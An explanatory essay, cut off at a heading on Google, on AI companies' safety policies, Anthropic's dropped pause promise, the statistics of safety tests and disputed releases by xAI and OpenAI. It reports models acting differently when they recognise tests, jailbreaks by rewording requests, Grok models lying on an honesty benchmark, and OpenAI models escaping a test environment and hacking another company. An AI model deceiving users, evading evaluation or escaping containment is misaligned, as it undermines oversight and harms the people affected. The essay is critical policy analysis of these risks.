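# AI Safety Policies and the Technical Evidence Behind Them

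## What a safety policy says and what assurance requires

An AI safety policy is a company's written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from the AI models it develops. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or methods its developers and users did not intend. Some companies call these policies safety frameworks. Most contain thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company commits to adding protections or holding a model back. Companies write the policies themselves, and at first no law required them to.

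A safety policy mainly records intentions. Judging whether a given AI system is safe requires test results and evidence about whether its protections work and whether they run in the product that the public uses. Companies and their critics disagree about how much of this evidence exists. Much of what is public concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, partly because it has published more than its competitors.

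### From the first policies to risk reports

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic (2023) published the first that September, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic modelled it on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded standards for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The policy required stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic also promised to pause if its models outgrew the protections it could provide, but later withdrew this promise. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind had its own policy by August 2024.

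At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it had chosen them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in France. The signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". However, they could withhold details of how they carried out the commitments if publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

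Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe protections for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine name conditions for halting a release, and eight name conditions for halting development. Seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing; otherwise, a dangerous model can look harmless. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that had joined the Seoul pledge but published no policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the policies.

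Companies release most of their evidence in two other documents, system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a new model and reports the company's tests and its judgement on safety. Risk reports are periodic, and in them a company argues how large the severe risks from its models are. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover every publicly released model, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its protections and explain whether the benefits justify it. It may redact evidence from the public version on legal, commercial, safety or privacy grounds, but it undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists.

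### Four kinds of statement

AI safety policies mix statements of very different weight. Anthropic drew one such distinction in 2023, when it wrote that higher safety levels might require a demonstration that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, could not bring out catastrophic behaviour, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

In the same policy, Anthropic committed not to release models at its third safety level until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe. Because this was a promise about future action, readers could learn nothing from it on the day of publication about how any model behaved.

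A company can report that it ran a test without reporting what it found. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its own deadline. The company was candid about the delay, but readers could not tell from this disclosure how the model had performed.

A test result states how a model performed on a test. The 2023 policy set one threshold at 50% success on a list of tasks relevant to whether a model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. "The model succeeded at 10% of the tasks" would be a test result, and a second laboratory could check it using the same model and tasks.

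A claim about risk in use goes further than any of these, because it covers what will happen among real users or inside the company. For example, Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Reaching such a conclusion from test results takes a good deal of judgement. Even deciding from test results whether a model has crossed a threshold can be hard. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

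### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is justified confidence that a specific safety claim is true of a specific system in its conditions of use. A company may be confident and wrong, so its confidence needs grounds that someone else can inspect. Engineers in older industries such as nuclear power set out those grounds in a safety case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough to run in a given setting. A safety case therefore contains a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them.

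Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website and claims that, when customers ask about paracetamol, fewer than one in 100,000 answers will recommend more than the maximum dose on the label. As evidence, the chain has a record of 1,000 test questions, none of which led the chatbot to recommend more than the maximum. It also has a separate program that checks every dose in an answer against the label and blocks any that is too high, and server logs showing that this program ran on every answer last month.

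People often forget to write down the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, the argument is roughly that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask, the checking program can read a dose however the chatbot phrases it, and nobody has changed the system since the test. If any of these is false, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though the evidence itself hasn't changed. For example, the argument fails if an engineer lets customers upload photographs of the packet after the test.

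### What a clean test record can support

How much are the 1,000 clean answers worth on their own? Let *p* be the true failure rate, the chance that any one answer contains an overdose, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

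(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly equal to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. A chatbot with that failure rate would pass the test about one time in twenty, and over a million answers it would recommend about 3,000 overdoses. To support its claim of less than one in 100,000 by testing alone, the pharmacy chain would need 300,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The chatbot may fail less than 0.3% of the time, or never, but 1,000 questions are too few to tell. The pharmacy's case therefore also relies on the checking program.

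Even this modest bound depends on conditions that AI tests often fail to meet, such as independence between trials. If a tester writes 20 questions and rewords each one 50 times, the test is closer to 20 independent trials than to 1,000, and the bound for 20 trials is about 14%.

The test cases must also come from the same population as real use. Suppose the pharmacy runs 300,000 trials, all in tidy English, but 1% of its customers write in a mixture of two languages, and the chatbot gets a tenth of its answers to them wrong. The rule gives a bound of 10 failures in a million, although the true rate is 1,000 in a million. More trials in tidy English would not reveal these failures.

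Models themselves can also cause a mismatch between test and use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment and behave differently in the two. Because of this evaluation awareness, test results show how a model behaves when it recognises a test, rather than in deployment.

Attackers undermine the calculation more than any of these problems. The rule concerns an average over inputs that arrive more or less at random, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that get past the protection. If one random phrasing in 100,000 succeeds, a program that tries 100,000 of them has about a 63% chance of finding one. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Anyone who finds a phrasing that works can reuse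 and share it, and the failure rate for the people using it may be close to 100%. The important measure is then how much skill and time an attack takes, which a count of clean trials does not provide.

### Six questions for a safety claim

Since a test record can be spotless and still prove little, a reader has to ask about more than the score. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong between a company's statement and the system in use:

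1. Could evidence show the claim to be false?
2. Does the test measure the danger?
3. Does the result hold for the system in use?
4. Is the safeguard running everywhere it should?
5. Has an outsider seen the evidence?
6. Does a bad result change the decision?

The pharmacy's claim names a dose, a kind of question and a rate, so everyone would recognise if it turned out to be false. Thresholds in safety policies are often less specific. One threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy concerns models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons, and two careful assessors could disagree about what counts as "significantly". METR observes that xAI and Magic instead rely heavily on scores in standard tests. Such scores give a clear threshold, but this is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. A multiple-choice virology test,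 for example, measures knowledge but not the laboratory skill that making a weapon also requires.

A test can also miss a danger because the testers did not try hard enough. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Red-teaming can fail in the same way. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find problems does not mean the risk is low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

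The product a company sells may differ from the system it tested. The product can include tools, instructions and later updates that were absent from the test. It also includes safeguards, the technical measures meant to prevent harm. A common one is the classifier, a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks those it identifies as dangerous. A classifier's score applies only to the traffic that passes through it, and companies deliberately let some traffic bypass it. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users, and mentions internal tools with fewer restrictions than its public products. There may be good reasons for both, but a company making a claim about a safeguard still has to state which uses the safeguard doesn't cover.

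Anthropic says it is working towards regular public review of its risk reports, but it commits to a full outside review only when a report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, can also request a review.

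A safety test protects people only if its results can affect the company's decision to release the model. Otherwise, it is just research, though perhaps useful. The Seoul signatories promised to let bad results stop a release, but Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

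### The dispute over evidence

Critics say that the published policies go further than the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues give this view some support. They describe the policies as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use, but judge their effectiveness uncertain. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply, because most policies are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. Unlike companies in aviation or nuclear power, AI companies typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. The missing evidence could show that the policies work or that they don't. There is some reason for caution, though, because a study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

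*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is one attempt to grade the policies themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an earlier report in the series Bengio chairs, finds that thresholds are often implicit in a company's chosen response and not based on measurable evidence of harm.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that company claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are "far too high-level and imprecise to cleanly 'verify' or 'disprove'", so it is too early to call for auditors to verify them. Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says companies and investigators should first produce and publish much more concrete evidence. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions and tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones.

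Companies can answer that imprecision is honest while the science is young. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. Companies can also point to decisions that tests have changed. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Such announcements count in the companies' favour on disclosure and willingness to act. They also show the limits of the tests, because the evaluations did not settle whether the models had crossed the thresholds.

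Outside review is also growing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions concealed nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot partly meets Cotra's request, though it covered only a single month and internal use, not public products. Anthropic has also committed to commissioning a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers will check whether the company followed its main procedures, and the policy expressly excludes substantive outcomes from their focus.

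## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to put certain protections in place if a model could do a certain dangerous thing, and to pause if those protections weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the general promise to pause in February 2026. In explaining why, people at the company were unusually frank about how such a promise works under commercial pressure.

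### From a test to a pause

In the first version, Anthropic sorted models into numbered safety levels. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level two. A model would reach level three if it raised the risk of catastrophic misuse substantially above the risk from search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had deployment measures, which covered the model's use, and containment measures, which covered its training and storage. Containment was needed because a thief could misuse a dangerous model even if the company had never released it.

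Under the rule on misuse, a model might, for example, become dangerous enough for the third level at 600 units of effective compute. Effective compute measures the computing power behind a model and also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger at about a sixth of that level, or 100 units, and to repeat them every time effective compute had grown fourfold. In the worst case, a model would be tested at 99 units and show no warning signs. The next test, at 396 units, would trigger with 204 units still to go before the danger point.

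Anthropic would then check whether it had the third level's containment measures. These required security good enough that criminal groups were unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and states could do so only at significant expense. If it had the measures, it would make sure they were active and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and study the model. If the test turned out to have been too cautious, the company would write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the danger point, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that point, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

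The procedure depends on knowing how far a model is from danger, and this was the first part to fail. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the figure. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees added little to the risk, which came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

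That same month, one of the rules worked as intended. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low, so it activated the third level's protections, including classifiers on inputs and outputs. It had these protections ready and did not pause.

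Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with much of this. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. He believes that without something very like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's protections). He says researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of it. Teams with other priorities also had to build the classifiers into the product, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to run the classifiers too. A public goal that the leadership supported made this easier. Karnofsky is uncertain whether the result was worth the effort, which makes his claim that the policy changed behaviour more believable.

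### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard on its own. The main differences from the version it replaced are these:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If the safeguards aren't ready | Use interim measures of equal strength. Failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of models at least as capable until security is adequate. | No general duty to stop. Anthropic promises delay in two competitive situations. |
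| If a competitor is careless | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its own safeguards, provided it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to act. | The company's own plan is separate from the industry-wide standard from the start. |
| Models that could help expert teams make new biological weapons | Anthropic expects to need a fourth level of protection, which it has yet to define. | Anthropic extends third-level protections to more uses and advises governments on detection and response. |
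| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated officer. | The same two people, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on risks from competitors' models. |

The third row, on models that could help expert teams make new biological weapons, shows how much the change matters in practice. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak such a model or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Its own plan promises less, so its commitment may fall short of the standard it recommends and thinks would keep the risk low.

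Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument. It would then delay until it could do the same.

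In a third situation, between these two, several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Neither promise applies to this situation, which Karnofsky thinks resembles the present. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

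After readers raised the point, Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic now writes in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that neither promise covers. This statement describes an attitude, and nobody could show that the company had violated it.

Anthropic's reasoning about competitors has changed substantially since 2023. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic rejected the argument that its models could acceptably pose a catastrophic risk because other companies' models already did. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By version 2.2, another developer's carelessness could be enough to justify lower safeguards. In version 3.0, competition is the stated reason for the policy's whole design. Version 2.2 listed the Seoul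 commitments among the pledges it helped to satisfy. Anthropic's rules no longer contain an unconditional promise, like the one made in Seoul, to hold back a model that is too risky.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also pointed to competitors that were pressing ahead.

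Keeping the promise had required relatively little of Anthropic in 2025, but according to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down so much that the effect would be the same. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged its own highest standard for securing model weights "currently not possible" to meet.

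Karnofsky also says the promise put pressure on Anthropic's testing. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its own policy would force it to slow down or stop, with little public benefit that he could see. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare the company's protections on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Karnofsky has a side in the debate, and his account supports the change he wanted. But it is also an awkward admission for an employee to make, because it could lead readers to doubt every earlier finding that a model fell below a threshold.

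Kaplan's and Karnofsky's reasons suggest different remedies. If the problem is that competitors won't stop, as Kaplan argues, only an agreement or a law covering all of them would help. Karnofsky's concern is that a company judges tests whose results could cost it a fortune. Removing the penalty for a bad result, or having someone else judge the tests, would reduce that pressure. Version 3.0 removes most of the penalty. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but under its own policy Anthropic still decides.

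### The incentive argument

Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard policies of this kind. The reasoning behind such a prediction needs no assumption that anyone at the company is acting in bad faith:

1. A pause is costly for the company that makes it, which loses sales and its place at the front.
2. The benefit is spread over everyone, and it shrinks if competitors carry on.
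3. The same company writes the rule, runs the tests, judges the results and can amend the rule.
4. Close to a threshold the results are ambiguous, so a careful assessor could defend either verdict.
5. The company therefore always has something cheaper to do than pause. It can find that the model falls short of the threshold, define the safeguards so loosely that it already meets them, or change the policy.

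Much of the argument depends on the fourth step, and Anthropic's experience supports it. The company found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky wrote that, more than nine months after activating the third-level protections and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence either way. He calls this range the grey zone and expects companies to be in it for a long time. He thinks a company that paused there would probably appear to be raising a false alarm.

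All three options in the fifth step appear in Anthropic's own accounts. Karnofsky felt drawn to the first. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have taken the second by defining the fourth and fifth levels so that compliance was easy, but it judged that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It took the third publicly and explained why.

The prediction looks mostly right. Anthropic dropped the promise that could have hurt its business most and kept much of the rest, including the classifiers. But it acted before any model had forced a pause, and Karnofsky says the main motive was to correct design flaws. The record fits a narrower version of the argument, in which a company keeps a voluntary promise while the burden is moderate and drops it when the burden threatens the business. If that version is right, policies like this can be expected to produce better filters and more documents,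 but can't be relied on to stop a company from training its next model.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

The case for the change is based on the total risk from all developers. Suppose a careful company's models add one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe each year. Pausing removes that risk, but the company's customers and researchers may move to less careful competitors. If the competitors' models then add more than one extra chance in a thousand, the pause has made the world more dangerous. Anthropic argues that this could happen because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It does not estimate how large the effect would be, and it says the situation has not yet arisen. The argument is sound within limits, but any company that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make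 it at any time.

A second argument is about honesty, which Karnofsky expects to be easier when a bad finding no longer triggers a shutdown. Anthropic wrote its earlier safety documents to show that it had met a standard, but a risk report is supposed to describe the actual level of risk. There is some evidence that publication disciplines the company. After Anthropic published a report on its third-level safeguards in 2025, staff considering a change to the classifiers often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Still, a company has commercial reasons to look safe even without a pause rule. Karnofsky also accepts that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good, and hopes that comparison between companies will.

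Version 3.0 also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals that Anthropic grades itself on. Karnofsky thinks people work harder towards an ambitious goal they can reach than towards one they can't. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching a set of experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals are easy to check, but they measure activity, and starting a security project doesn't make the model weights harder to steal until the project works.

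Critics see the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says it abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made them. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so in the text, but concedes that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Mowshowitz and Karnofsky can both be right, but if Anthropic could always revise the promise, then it was always weaker than it appeared, and the same is true of the promises in version 3.0.

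Karnofsky doubts that any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, and thinks companies should admit this. Governments would then learn that they can't leave the matter to the companies. The admission is useful, but other companies that made a similar promise may now withdraw it too. Anthropic counts it as a success that other companies adopted similar policies after it did. The change does not remove any legal duties, which Anthropic addresses in a separate compliance document.

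### Grading the policies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Anthropic scored highest, with 35%. The score predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so it applies to a version that still contained the promise to pause.

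The second is the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that called in 2023 for a pause on training the most powerful models. The institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, gave none higher than a C+, and found that four had weakened or voided pledges to pause. The finding about pledges is more informative than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old text with the new, and because it shows that more than one company has retreated. The grades depend on which indicators the institute chose and how it weighted them, and an organisation that favours a pause may weigh a lost pledge more heavily than Karnofsky would.

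Grades of this kind are useful for finding gaps. A reader can tell from the document alone that a company sets no numerical limit on risk or doesn't say who may halt a release, and a company that hasn't written these things down probably has no settled way of doing them. Grades also make it harder for a company to drop a promise unnoticed.

The grades are much weaker as evidence about whether a company's models are safe. A grader working from the text would have given Anthropic's pause promise the same credit on the day it was made as on the day before the company withdrew it. A company that promises to pause but wouldn't can outscore one that admits it wouldn't, although neither would pause. A score of 35% is a share of the marks on a checklist, so it doesn't measure how often a classifier fails or show whether it runs on every product. To show that the grades track safety, someone would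 have to compare them with outcomes, such as how long skilled attackers need to break each company's safeguards. Even that would be weak evidence, because there are only nine or twelve companies to compare.

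## Three model releases judged against the companies' own rules

Comparing a particular release with the rule in force that day tests a policy better than grading its text does. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, does this on its Watchtower dashboard, which records changes to AI companies' safety policies and what the group regards as violations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's complaints about releases by xAI, OpenAI and Google. The group is a party to these disputes, and Gallagher gets one important figure wrong, so the companies' own documents are better evidence where they exist.

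### xAI and the lying test

xAI makes the Grok models. In the risk policy it published on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measure whether a model says what it believes when it is under pressure to lie. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the test's three steps. For example, a tester tells a model to act as a sales assistant for a vitamin company, and a customer asks whether vitamin C cures colds. The tester records the answer, asks the same question in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two. If the model consistently says no in the neutral setting but told the customer yes, it lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, and the honesty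 score is one minus that rate. Evasive answers therefore count as honest, as do answers on subjects where the model has no consistent belief.

The limit was lenient, since a model could lie on 49% of the questions and pass. The test may also have measured the wrong thing. xAI used MASK because a tendency to deceive may make a model harder to control, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from AI Lab Watch, objected that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies to a customer because its instructions demand it would not necessarily deceive its developers to pursue its own aims.

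Six days after publishing the limit, xAI issued the card for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It suggested that the result came from its safety training, which had taught the model to answer every query that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

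xAI's policy did leave some room for exceptions. Its closing section allowed that for some types of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. But the company did not invoke that passage in the card or weigh any benefits. It also wrote that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the test at all. In a coda to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the critic noted that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its rule, and wondered what account of losing control would leave out agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself. xAI's explanation has some force, because a programmer fixing a bug rarely asks for help deceiving anyone. However, the limit covered deployment in general, and a company that wants to exempt coding models can say so before it has a failing result.

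Gallagher doesn't mention a second breach, in September, which lacked even this excuse. Grok 4 Fast was a general model that could answer with or without first reasoning through a problem. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports dishonesty rates of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. xAI's policy said it used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, to tell its models not to deceive users. The card is inconsistent about whether xAI had done so for this model, but its discussion of the results says the deployed prompt contained no explicit instruction of that kind. Adding a few sentences about truthfulness cut the rates to 21% and 54%, so the version without reasoning would have failed either way. xAI recommended that developers who needed a truthful model add the instruction themselves.

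The next release passed, narrowly. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% in November. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the card lists it as a dishonesty rate. On 1,000 questions, the gap between 49% and the limit is about ten answers. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

or about three percentage points either way. On a fresh set of similar questions, the model could easily have failed. xAI wrote that honesty training had lowered the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, yet both versions lied more often than Grok 4.

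| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Under 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Under 50% |
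| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | Summer 2026 | 0.67% (new grading) | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% (new grading) | None |

xAI (2025) kept the limit in the December 2025 version of its policy and said the document complied with California's new AI safety law. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a large improvement. It gave no MASK result for the version in which several agents work together, because the test interferes with the agents' instructions, so nobody outside the company could check whether that version met the rule.

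xAI then dropped the MASK threshold in its June 2026 policy, and instead makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The company also changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. This correction is reasonable, and it might apply to the vitamin seller example above. But because xAI changed the model and the grading together, readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to under 1% came from greater honesty. xAI also corrected the figure for Grok 4.6 in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), five days after the card's original date.

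### OpenAI and the word "ambiguous"

OpenAI's dispute is about the meaning of a sentence. The *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It has two risk levels, High and Critical. A High rating for cybersecurity calls for tighter security and safeguards against misuse by outsiders. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model on a large scale internally.

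Hacking skill matters for misalignment because a model that tried to copy itself out of OpenAI's servers, or to sabotage the company's research, would have to get past security. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that strong cyber ability removes that obstacle. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. OpenAI could not rule out that it was High, so it applied the classification as a precaution.

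OpenAI then applied its safeguards against misuse. Inside the company, a monitoring system reviewed the model's work only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on safeguards for internal use, but argued that it didn't need to. In a note in the card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could seem to require misalignment safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating. It said it had meant to require them only when that rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

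Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was unambiguous. On their reading, the High rating alone triggered the safeguards, and OpenAI was adding a condition after the fact. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, agreed. The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that stand-in tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy.

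OpenAI's case is weak even on its own reading of its rules, because the company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The other evidence in the card is mixed. A US government testing centre saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI itself thought the model's simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI was also inconsistent in assuming that the model had High cyber ability when it could not rule this out, but lacked long-range autonomy when it could not properly measure it.

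The argument about autonomy became harder to repeat in July 2026, when two later OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …*, reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The hack is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, since newer and stronger models carried it out. But it does show that the missing test concerned a real ability, which OpenAI's models acquired within months.

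No ruling has settled the February dispute. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. OpenAI promised in the system card to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes delay major work for safety, though it came after an incident and not because of the disputed sentence.

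### Google and the updated Deep Think

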